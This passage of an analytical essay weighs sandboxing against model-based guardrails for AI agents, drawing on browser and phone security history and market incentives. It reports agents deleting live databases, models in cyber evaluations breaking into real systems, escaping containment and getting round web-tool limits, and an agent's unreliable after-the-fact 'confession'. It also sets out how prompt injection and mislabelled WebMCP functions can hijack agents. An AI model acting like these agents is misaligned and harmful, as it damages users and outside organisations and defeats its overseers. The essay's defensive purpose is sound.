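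OpenAI made these estimates about its own safeguards, after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction can also leave a substantial risk when many agents are running. Suppose one attempt in ten would have led to a break-in without the guardrails and one in 1,000 with them. If each of the 898 tasks had one independent attempt, the chance of at least one break-in would still be 59% (1 − 0.999⁸⁹⁸).

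After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test machines connected to the internet from the start. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise and used basic techniques to break in.

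The instructions probably made the problem worse, because they described a limit that didn't exist. Anthropic thinks a prompt that specified which systems were in scope would likely have kept the models off the internet. The three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Newer models may handle such situations better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

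In the most serious of the three incidents, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. A properly closed network would have prevented all of this unless the models had also found a way out, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic says its normal product safeguards, which were off for the tests, would have blocked the behavior too.

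Containment has held elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search of recent internal evaluations that ran inside the company's own sandbox software. The search found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach something outside. Models exploited some configuration mistakes, but none of these compromised an outside system. Anthropic has also added a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person, so its response to a containment failure included a new guardrail.

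In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further, less serious behavior, some of it on the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or access token, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents similar accidents in those evaluations but makes the tests less like ordinary use, where agents have web access.

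### The missing limits

The table compares the eight main cases. The fourth column is a judgment about what would have stopped the harm or made it smaller.

| Case | Access the agent had | Guardrails present | Limit that was missing | Was the harm undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Instruction to freeze changes | Separate development database | Yes, data recovered |
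| PocketOS, April 2026 | Key to the whole hosting account | Written rules | Key for domains only, or delayed deletion | Data recovered, but customers had lost a day |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Reportedly an operator's role | Not reported | Narrower role, or a second person's review | Service returned after a reported 13 hours |
| GitHub connector, May 2025 | All the owner's repositories | Model's training | Access to one repository | Demonstration only |
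| Phishing exercise, February 2026 | Cloud keys and an open network | Model's training and other safeguards | Blocked upload, keys out of reach | Exercise only |
| Cowork upload | Chosen folder and approved addresses | Model's training | Check on whose account received the files | Uploaded files can't be recalled |
| OpenAI's evaluation, July 2026 | Internal package service | Model's training, with product safeguards off | Stronger isolation of that service | No, agents had copied private data |
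| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Internet access left on by mistake | Safety training, with product safeguards off | The closed network Anthropic thought it had | No, models had reached private data |

In the first five cases, the agent already had or could obtain the permissions it needed to take the harmful action, so narrower permissions would have helped however the model behaved. Most of these limits were ordinary. Companies separated development databases from live ones long before agents existed, and Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions. These incidents are little evidence that builders lacked containment because nobody knew how to build it.

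Incident reports don't prove that the right limit was easy to see beforehand. PocketOS would have needed to know what its domain key could do. Anthropic had a list of approved addresses and had thought about where data could go, but it had not thought about every function available at its own address. Before an incident, a builder would have had to pick the missing one-line rule from among many others, most of which would only have got in the way.

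The last two rows instead suggest that a builder with a strong sandbox still needs guardrails when the agent is good at finding flaws, because the agent may keep looking until it finds one. Most office and coding agents don't work on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, so these cases don't measure the risk in ordinary products. But the models involved included Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the skill to find such flaws isn't confined to experimental systems.

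### What goes unreported

Prevented accidents rarely become news. One near miss is public only because the user thought the damage had been done. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (May 2026) complained that Railway's own agent had erased a database while investigating a crash. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the deletion as a proposed change that had never taken effect. Railway's agent stages destructive operations for the user to review, and this one was discarded.

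Data theft can go unnoticed. Anthropic's engineers note that when planted text leads an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Anthropic had been able to contact two of the three organizations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. A deleted database draws attention immediately, so public reports probably overstate how common deletions are relative to leaks.

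A company can miss incidents even when it searches its own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no other case as serious. At OpenAI, a team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant that behavior was.

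Companies write many of these accounts, and each has an interest in where the blame falls. Amazon blames a misconfigured role rather than its AI product. Railway describes its new protections and promotes its own products for agents. It claims that one of them makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" because it offers only a limited set of tools, but an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and had contacted a lawyer. The OpenAI incident has had more outside scrutiny, because METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the models' behavior separately and published their own report.

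Some of the evidence comes from the agents themselves, which is why TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) advises caution about the PocketOS story. The agent wrote its "confession" after the deletion, in answer to Crane's question. A model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't accurately record why it acted, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which is a simpler matter. The request to Railway is much firmer evidence because Railway confirms receiving it.

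A limit that seems sufficient might also not have prevented an incident. Cursor's sandbox, for example, blocks network access by default, so it would have stopped the agent's first attempt to contact Railway. But the agent could then have asked permission to run the command outside the sandbox. Crane or a colleague would have seen a request that identified the volume only by a long string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that it held the live database. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A key that couldn't delete volumes would have prevented the deletion even if someone had approved the command.

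## How browsers and phones came to contain programs

Web browsers and phones routinely run strangers' code, nearly always in a sandbox that the user doesn't have to set up. In the 1990s, a web page could install a program with full access to the computer if the user clicked "Yes". Containment became the default after the companies that controlled browsers and phones imposed it on every developer, offered standard interfaces for the access programs still needed, and kept the burden small enough that few users noticed.

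This history applies only partly to agents. A web page or phone app can usually work in isolation, but much of an agent's value comes from working across accounts and applications. Google has tried to extend the browser's boundaries to an agent in Chrome, using a language model to help decide where to set those boundaries.

### Java applets and ActiveX controls

In the mid-1990s, two technologies let web pages carry programs. Java applets, from Sun Microsystems, ran in a sandbox, so they couldn't read or write files on the user's disk and could open network connections only to the server they came from. Microsoft's ActiveX controls were ordinary Windows programs that a page could install through Internet Explorer. The browser showed the user who had signed the control and asked whether to install it. If the user agreed, the control ran with all the user's privileges.

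A signature identifies a program's publisher but doesn't limit what the program does. In 1996, the programmer Fred McLain demonstrated this with a properly signed control called Exploder, which shut down the visitor's computer. The next year, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, showed a control that added a payment to the queue in Quicken, a personal finance program. Trusting a publisher, like trusting a well-trained model, doesn't limit the damage if the trust is misplaced.

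Java's sandbox was too restrictive for many useful programs, so from 1997 users could let a signed applet run outside it, which brought back the weakness of ActiveX. Princeton researchers found serious bugs in the sandbox in 1996, and in 2012 the Flashback malware used a Java flaw to infect an estimated 600,000 Macs. Applets have now almost vanished from the web. Sandboxes for agents face the same pressures from users who need exceptions and attackers who find flaws.

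### Chromium's sandbox

For most of the web's first 15 years, the browser was a single program running with the user's privileges, so a flaw in its image-decoding code could give an attacker access to everything the user could reach. Google's developers assumed that such flaws would always exist. *A new approach to browser security* (2008), from the team behind Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, called perfect code almost impossible for a project of that size. It added that a browser spends most of its time on untrusted input. An agent that reads web pages also spends most of its time on such input.

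*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) explains how the developers split the browser into a kernel and a renderer. The browser kernel runs with the user's privileges and manages passwords, cookies, files and the network. The renderer interprets web pages and runs their scripts in a sandbox that blocks nearly all direct access to the operating system. If a page needs something from outside the sandbox, the renderer has to send a request to the kernel, which checks it. For instance, the kernel downloads a site's icon but leaves the decoding to a renderer, because image decoders have often had security flaws.

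To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues worked out where in Chromium each of the 129 security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008 would have been. They placed 87 in the renderer. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run any code, the sandbox would have limited the damage from 38, or 70%. Another 11 would have been in the kernel, and a larger sandbox wouldn't have helped with 8 of those. The analysis was hypothetical, was done by people working for Google, and didn't count attacks on the sandbox itself.

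A flaw the team found in its own browser was a more direct test. The flaw let a web page request the contents of any address, including files on the user's disk. The kernel blocked the file requests, although its developers hadn't known about the flaw when they wrote the check. It still allowed requests for other websites, because ordinary pages need to load images from them.

Researchers had already designed browsers with stronger isolation. Tahoma gave each website its own virtual machine, but each site had to publish a list of its addresses, and the user had to approve each site. Another product ran the whole browser in a virtual machine with no access to the user's files, so the user couldn't upload a photo. Chromium's designers instead required that websites work without changes. The browser passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and the team visited the 500 most popular sites by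 hand and fixed what broke. Chromium's isolation was weaker than Tahoma's, but millions of people used the browser.

Compatibility also left a large hole in the sandbox. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside it with the user's full privileges, because existing websites depended on plug-ins that could do almost anything. Chrome later put Flash in a sandbox and dropped support for the older kind of plug-in. MCP servers are now a similar exception to sandboxing in Zed and Claude Cowork.

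### Isolating one site from another

The 2008 design protected the user's files but not their web accounts. One renderer could hold pages from several sites, so an attacker who took it over could get the cookies that kept the user logged in to every site, along with any saved passwords.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome closed much of this gap. Each renderer now handles pages from a single site, and the kernel keeps most other sites' sensitive data away from it. The hardest part was handling pages inside other pages, such as one company's advertisement in a frame on another's news article. The existing software assumed that all the frames on a page shared one process. The new implementation was almost 450,000 lines of code.

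Site isolation increased Chrome's total memory use by 9–13% and page load time by less than 2.25%. Reis and colleagues limited this overhead partly by letting pages from the same site share a process and by starting new processes before the network request finished. Google had begun the work years earlier, but the Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, made it urgent. Spectre exploits how processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and it lets a script read other data in its own process. Spectre works even without a bug in the browser, so the safest course was to keep other sites' data out of that process.

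According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 67 turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop, and Chrome 77 brought it to Android for sites where users log in. Firefox began rolling out its own version in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that separate operating-system processes were the only way to protect memory against attacks like Spectre.

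The need to keep existing sites working also limited this design. Chrome treats all of a site's subdomains as one unit, because up to 13.4% of page loads use an old feature that changes which subdomain a page counts as. Chrome also still lets pages include images and scripts from other sites.

Chrome took about ten years to get from protecting files to protecting accounts. Codex and Zed are roughly where Chrome was in 2008, since their sandboxes limit changes to files by default but leave keys readable. Agent builders can reuse isolation tools that browser makers had to develop, so they may need less time. However, Google could change both Chrome's kernel and its renderers, whereas an agent's credentials come from outside services, and only those services can offer narrower ones.

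### From Vista's prompts to phone permissions

Ordinary desktop programs never went through the same change. For years, most home users of Windows ran as administrators, and so did every program they started. Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). Programs now started with ordinary rights even if the user was an administrator, and Windows asked the user for consent when a program needed more.

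Users complained about the number of prompts. David Cross, a manager at Microsoft, said in 2008 that the prompts were partly meant to annoy people, because their complaints would push developers to write programs that didn't need administrator rights. Microsoft's figures give some evidence that this worked. The number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from about 775,000 to 168,000 in the year to August 2008. Prompts can therefore lead developers to change their software even if most users answer them badly.

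But UAC protected the operating system more than the user's own work. A program with ordinary rights could still read and delete all of the user's documents, and most of the damage a coding agent can do on a laptop needs no administrator rights.

Phones had no such backlog of old programs to support. When Apple and Google opened their app stores in 2008, both ran each app in its own sandbox. Android gives every app a separate user identity within the operating system, so one app can't open another's private files. Both companies applied the sandbox without asking users, and used permissions only for exceptions, such as access to contacts or the camera.

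Android at first listed these permissions when the user installed an app, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. Android 6.0, released in October 2015, asked for each sensitive permission when an app first needed it, and let the user refuse it or withdraw it later. Developers could keep the old list by building for an older version of Android. Google largely ended this practice in 2018, when it began requiring new apps and updates in its store to target a recent version.

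From its early years, the iPhone prompted users for permission when an app tried to use their location. Apple extended the prompts to contacts, calendars and photos in 2012, a few months after users discovered that the social app Path had been uploading their address books. That one change to the operating system covered every app on the phone. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could similarly protect all its own customers by adding a delay, but nobody could add the same delay at every hosting company.

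### How people responded to the prompts

In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) observed and interviewed 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7. All 45 used an administrator account, 91% didn't know the benefits of a less powerful one, and 69% didn't use User Account Control (UAC) correctly. None of them had chosen least privilege, so any protection they had came from Microsoft's default.

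Android's install-time permission lists did no better. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. A minority noticed the lists and understood them reasonably well. They can protect other users by leaving a bad review, because everyone installs the same app. But an agent's command usually appears once, to one person, so there are no earlier users to warn them.

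Asking for permission when an app first uses a resource gives people more context, but only for that first use. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people phones that recorded every use of a protected resource for a week. The phones logged 27 million uses, about three-quarters of them while the app wasn't visible on the screen. Interviewed afterwards, at least 80% of participants said they would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests.

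Their objections depended on the circumstances. Someone might want a map app to use their location during a drive but not overnight, and a single "Allow" covers both. Asking every time would not have worked either, because apps used sensitive resources several times a minute. Apple and Google later let users choose between allowing access all the time and only while the app is in use. "Don't ask again" in a coding agent has the same weakness as the single "Allow". A user who selects it for a deployment command while testing may also have approved that command for the live service.

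The best contrary evidence comes from browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For security certificate warnings, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The data come from people's own browsing, so they are more realistic than a laboratory study's, but they don't show which clicks were mistakes, and certificate warnings often have harmless causes.

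Phishing warnings are rare and appear only after the browser has found evidence that the page is dangerous, whereas most of an agent's approval prompts concern harmless commands. The warning data therefore supports showing people a few well-chosen alerts, but gives little reason to expect careful answers to dozens of routine prompts. The gap between the two browsers' results for certificate warnings also suggests that design matters, although the browsers had different users and Firefox was more likely to remember an earlier exception.

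### Granting access through ordinary actions

A system can avoid many prompts by treating something the user already does as permission. When someone uploads a file in Chromium, the browser kernel displays the file picker, and the user's choice authorizes the upload. The page never gets access to the rest of the disk. Barth and colleagues compare this to an earlier design called a powerbox. The permission is slightly broader than a single upload, because it covers every page in the same renderer process and lasts as long as that process runs.

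*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) generalized the idea by proposing that the operating system supply special buttons, such as one for taking a photo, for developers to place inside their apps. When the user presses the camera button, the system treats that single press as a narrow permission and opens the camera for that app. The operating system draws the button and checks that a real press occurred, so an app can't disguise it or press it itself.

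Phones have since adopted part of this. On recent versions of Android and iOS, an app can open a system photo picker and receive only the pictures the user selects, without permission to see the whole library. Google is testing something similar for Chrome extensions, according to Pixel Magazine's *Chrome prepara mudança séria nas permissões das extensões* (2026). In an experimental version of Chrome, a new extension can access a page only when the user clicks the extension, unless the user has allowed it on all sites. One drawback is that an ad blocker or password manager seems broken until the user remembers to click it.

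For agents, the method works when the user can point to everything the task needs:

| Task | Action that could grant access | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a report | Choosing the file | Little, if the agent can't send data out |
| Edit a project | Choosing the folder | The folder may contain keys or work without a backup |
| Fill in the form on screen | Sharing that browser tab | The page may contain planted text |
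| Reply to a customer | Pressing a system "Send" button under the draft | The agent has to wait for the user |
| Compare hotels and flights | None that names every site | The agent finds the sites as it works |
| Repair a failed build overnight | None at the time | Nobody is there to act |

Claude Cowork already treats choosing a folder as permission to work in it. The last two tasks are harder because the user also leaves the choice of resources to the agent. Typing "clean up old branches" is also deliberate, but it doesn't identify exact branches the way a file picker identifies an exact file. In current products, a model interprets the request, and a behavioral guardrail then determines what the user has authorized.

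### Platform owners, standard interfaces and unnoticed isolation

Browsers and phones had platform owners that could impose containment on every developer. A website's developer can't make Chrome run the site's code outside its sandbox, and an iPhone developer can't ship an ordinary app without Apple's sandbox. But owning the platform didn't guarantee containment. Microsoft controlled both Windows and Internet Explorer and still gave ActiveX controls the user's full privileges.

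A local coding agent runs as an ordinary desktop program, so its developer decides whether to add containment. OpenAI did, but a competitor can leave it off. *Microsoft Execution Containers* announced the Microsoft toolkit mentioned earlier for Windows 11 in October 2026, but agents that don't use it still run as before. For now, the toolkit is closer to a tool for willing developers than to the rules of an app store.

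Standard interfaces let platform owners control what programs could do. A phone app gets contacts through one specific function, so the system can identify the request and describe it to the user. Shell commands and clicks on a website don't correspond to specific functions in this way.

The isolation also had to go mostly unnoticed. Chrome's users didn't have to configure site isolation, and websites worked largely as before. Agents lose more under strict limits, as Davidovich and colleagues found in their locked-down environment. Some of that loss comes from tools written for an open environment, and developers could adapt those tools, as Windows developers did after Vista. The rest comes from work that needs what the sandbox blocks.

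### Google's agent in Chrome

Google designed Chrome's sandbox and site isolation to keep websites apart, and then had to add an agent that works across them. The agent, auto browse, launched in January 2026 and uses Google's Gemini model to carry out tasks on the web. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of the agent opening several airline and hotel sites to compare prices for a family trip.

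The comparison with older programs is weakest for site isolation, which keeps a malicious page's code away from the user's email. An agent that reads both the page and the email puts their text into the same model, and it can act on the email site as the logged-in user. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) acknowledged that agents must by their nature work across websites, and warned that a compromised agent with no restrictions could effectively bypass site isolation.

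Google responded with a design called Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly one web address, including its subdomain. For each task, the design keeps one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. If a page includes a frame from an unlisted origin, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model. So an agent copying a recipe's ingredients into a shopping cart could read the recipe site and act on the shop's site, but it couldn't open the user's bank site.

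A language model helps to set these limits. Before the agent visits a new origin, a variant of a model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The main critic checks each proposed action. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so text planted on a page can't reach it directly. Progent protects its first rules in a similar way. However, the critic has less information to work with, and a false but plausible reason for visiting a site could still lead it to approve the visit.

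Other parts of the design are fixed rules. Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits banking and medical sites on a list, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. If the model writes a web address itself, Chrome checks that the address is already publicly known, because an invented one could carry private data to an attacker. For purchases and messages, however, Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" and involve the user. That wording suggests recognizing a consequential action still depends partly on a model.

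The origin limits also don't restrict what happens within a permitted site. If the task involves the user's email, the agent can read a planted message there and can reply to it. Stopping that reply depends on the critic, the user's confirmation, and a classifier that scans pages for prompt injection. Protecting one part of an account from another would need separate permissions for the site's different functions.

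Parker said that the first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the list of origins where the agent could act. When Berschadski (2026) described the system again in August 2026, in *Future Mode Part 2*, the main parts were still the critic, limits on origins, a log of the agent's work and human approval for high-stakes actions. Berschadski didn't mention separate lists for reading and acting, so it is unclear whether Google has added the read-only list. Neither post reports how often attacks succeed or how often the limits block useful work.

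Berschadski adds that, in businesses, an agent can't access data that the employee it works for isn't allowed to see. This prevents some confused deputy problems but falls short of least privilege.

Google has meanwhile widened access to auto browse, bringing it to Chrome on Android in May. McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google extended it in December to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India.

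### Other companies' agents in the browser

Google's two posts describe limits on its own agent, but people also use other agents in Chrome. In October 2026, OpenAI let users give ChatGPT control of their Chrome tabs, as Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*. Many other agents control browsers through software-testing interfaces, which are designed on the assumption that whoever is in control can be trusted completely.

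Chromium engineers have proposed changing one of these interfaces, WebDriver BiDi. Notimerica's *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) describes a "restricted session" in which an agent starts with only default permissions and has to request more. A list determines which sites the agent can visit, which commands it can send and which events it can receive. These limits can be applied to particular tabs. The browser could show the user which tabs an agent controls and let them pause it or withdraw permissions. The engineers want the system to work across browsers, but it is at an early stage. The system also can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes data, so permission to click on a page covers both.

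A second proposal, WebMCP, would let websites offer agents specific, named functions, so that agents don't have to work out where to click. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) describes a trial starting with Chrome 149. With these functions, a browser could allow "search flights" and ask about "buy ticket", much as a phone has separate permissions for the camera and the contacts. Website developers would have to write the functions, just as someone has to write ceLLMate's sitemaps.

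A website writes the names and descriptions of its own functions, so named functions alone don't make an agent safe. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports a warning in Chrome's guidance that the tools can be used to manipulate an agent. A malicious shop could label its purchase function "check price", and a browser that relied on the label would let the purchase through. On a phone, Apple or Google defines the function that opens the camera, so an app can't rename it.

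## Who gains and who pays

Apple and Google could impose containment on every app developer, but the builder of a desktop agent mostly decides for itself how much to include. The builder earns money from an agent that is easy to set up and rarely asks for permission, while users and outsiders bear much of the damage when the agent goes wrong. Buyers can't easily judge containment, so they don't pay extra for it, and builders supply too little.

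Older research on computer security supports each step of this argument, but agent products fit it only partly. Two examples count against a simple version of it: Codex's default sandbox, and Anthropic's use of auto mode by default for its own work, where the company bears the losses. As of December 2026, official guidance on containing agents is advisory, the American liability proposals are not law, and the EU has withdrawn its own.

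### The builder's calculation

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the party that can protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails.

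Some of the damage also falls on people who never chose the product. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to keep their computers from being used against Amazon. The customers who couldn't collect their rental cars after the PocketOS deletion had no say in which coding agent the company used.

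A simple model shows how the premises fit together. Suppose containment would cost the builder *k* per user, counting engineering, support and lost sales, and would prevent *D* of expected damage. The builder bears a share *s* of that damage, users bear a share *u*, and outsiders bear the rest. If buyers recognize and pay for a fraction *q* of the protection they would get, containment is profitable for the builder when

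(*s* + *q* × *u*) × *D* > *k*

Containment is worthwhile for society when the damage it prevents, *D*, exceeds its cost, *k*. Suppose it costs $10 and prevents $40 of damage, of which 10% would fall on the builder, 60% on users and 30% on outsiders. If buyers can't recognize containment at all, the builder gains only $4 from adding it and leaves it out, although adding it would have saved society $30 after its cost. If buyers recognize and pay for half of their protection, the builder gains another $12, for a total of $16, and adds it. The damage to outsiders doesn't affect the builder's decision in either case.

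The same inequality applies to a classifier, so on its own it can explain why builders invest too little in all kinds of safety, but not why they prefer guardrails. It explains that preference only if containment costs the builder more than a guardrail does. This is plausible because a classifier lets the agent keep the user's access and work with fewer interruptions, which helps sell the product. A strict sandbox may break some of the user's tools on the first day.

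### Shipping first and securing later

Anderson also explains why security tends to come late. Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, and users find it hard to switch, so the first company to win a large market can keep it. Anderson argues that this makes it rational for companies to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

A company with a new platform also needs other developers to build for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed something equally dangerous. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), add that once a vendor dominates its market, it often adds excessive security to lock customers in.

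Agent builders likewise want their products to work with as many outside tools as possible, and several of their sandboxes don't cover MCP servers. Claude Code, Cursor and Zed all added sandboxes to existing products. The lock-in part of the argument fits less well, because a programmer can run Codex and Claude Code on the same folder and switch between them in minutes. A builder therefore can't count on keeping customers while it catches up on security.

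### What buyers can judge

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when only sellers know which is which. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on sale and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson and Moore argue that software works the same way. Buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software, and often vendors can't either, so buyers have no reason to pay for security and vendors have little reason to provide it.

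Someone trying out an agent will notice within an hour how often it interrupts. But they have to study the documentation, if the developer has published any, to find out which keys the agent can read from inside its sandbox.

But guardrails are even harder to judge than containment. A skilled buyer can test in a minute whether a sandbox blocks a write outside the project, but needs hundreds of cases or more to estimate a classifier's miss rate. Anthropic published its sandbox's code so that others could audit the boundary. If buyers' ignorance were the whole problem, builders would have reason to advertise containment, because customers can check it. So the lemons argument explains weak security in general better than it explains a preference for guardrails.

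Independent tests could inform buyers, but Anderson warns that the result can depend on who pays. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs comparison in which auto mode did better than Codex. The comparison may still be right, but a buyer would learn more from one that customers or insurers had paid for.

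### Why users refuse the effort

Users could demand more containment or set it up themselves. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that ignoring security advice is often rational, because the effort of following it is certain and the harm is rare. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average loss is six minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes longer than that each day takes more time than it saves.

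The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. If a developer answers 50 prompts a day, spends five seconds on each and works 230 days a year, the prompts take about 16 hours a year. If agents destroy 20 hours of work for one developer in 20 each year, the average loss is one hour per developer. The prompts would then take more time than they save, even if developers caught every dangerous command. If developers caught 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the prompts would save each developer an average of about eight minutes a year.

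Rare disasters only partly change the result. If one developer in 1,000 also lost 20,000 hours of a company's work, the average loss would rise to 21 hours. Perfect reviewers would then save more time than they spent, but reviewers who caught 13.6% of problems would still save less than three hours. Herley's cases were also milder, because American banks refunded most fraud losses. A developer whose agent deletes a database may get nothing back.

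Herley's reasoning counts much less against a sandbox that is on by default, since it requires little effort from most users. It also implies that people won't install a sandbox themselves and will turn off one that keeps blocking their work.

### Testing the argument against products

If builders mainly protect themselves, containment should be strongest where their own property is at risk. Claude.ai fits this prediction, because its containers protect Anthropic's servers. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to use them. Cloud companies isolated customers' code long before agents existed, so the tools were ready. Claude.ai's container also blocks little that its users want, because their files aren't on that server.

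If the incentive argument is right, products that run on the user's machine should have much weaker containment. Claude Code's defaults fit this prediction, but those of Codex and Zed don't. Claude Cowork is perhaps the hardest case to explain, because it also runs on the user's computer, yet Anthropic gave it a virtual machine to protect office workers who can't judge shell commands. A defender of the argument could reply that an accident among office workers would hurt Anthropic's reputation more. But if the argument can explain both a strong sandbox and a missing one in this way, it no longer predicts much.

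Builders' internal use of agents is a better test, because there they bear most of the loss themselves. OpenAI requires its employees to keep Codex in a sandbox but lets customers choose full access, as the incentive argument would predict. Anthropic's practice is evidence against that argument, because auto mode is the default for all Claude Code work inside the company, where its agents have a great deal of access. In one session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

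Anthropic's engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and they said it made their developers more productive. So a company can grant broad access even when it bears the risk itself instead of passing it to others, though it may be underestimating that risk.

### Reputation, business customers and rivalry

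Akerlof described several ways markets cope with hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have valuable brand names, and a widely reported deletion could lose them customers.

Reputation gives builders a reason to prevent failures only when customers notice them and know whom to blame. Customers will notice a deleted database, but they may never learn of a leak through an authorized account. Blame is also easy to dispute, as when Crane held Cursor and Railway responsible and when Amazon pointed to its own access settings. Reputation therefore probably gives builders more reason to prevent obvious accidents than hidden leaks.

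Business customers have more expertise and bargaining power than individuals, and their security teams questioned Anthropic about the lack of live monitoring in Cowork. But some of the pressure from businesses favored guardrails. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, describes Nuro, a self-driving technology company whose engineers hated approving commands. Its security and legal staff thought it too dangerous to skip permissions. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a compromise in which a small model would approve the routine 90% of actions and send sensitive ones to a person on Slack, but he dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

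Nuro's engineers already wanted a classifier before Anthropic sold them one. Some customers also add containment themselves. Gusto, a business software company, sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that limits which tools they can use. Nuro's engineers use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands. These examples come from success stories that Anthropic chose to publish, and a small company may have nobody who can build a proxy like Gusto's.

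Builders also compete on security. Anthropic's announcement of the new default compared Claude Code directly with Codex, and the company stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses. Both moves suggest that customers care about safety. But the announcement compared attack success rates, which buyers can read off a chart. Nobody publishes an equally simple score for how many keys an agent can reach, so this competition gives builders more reason to improve guardrails than to narrow permissions.

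### Productivity and fewer interruptions

Builders openly say they want agents to work longer without stopping. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that permission prompts have "large productivity costs", because a team of agents can't halt every few minutes for approval to make an ordinary web request. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

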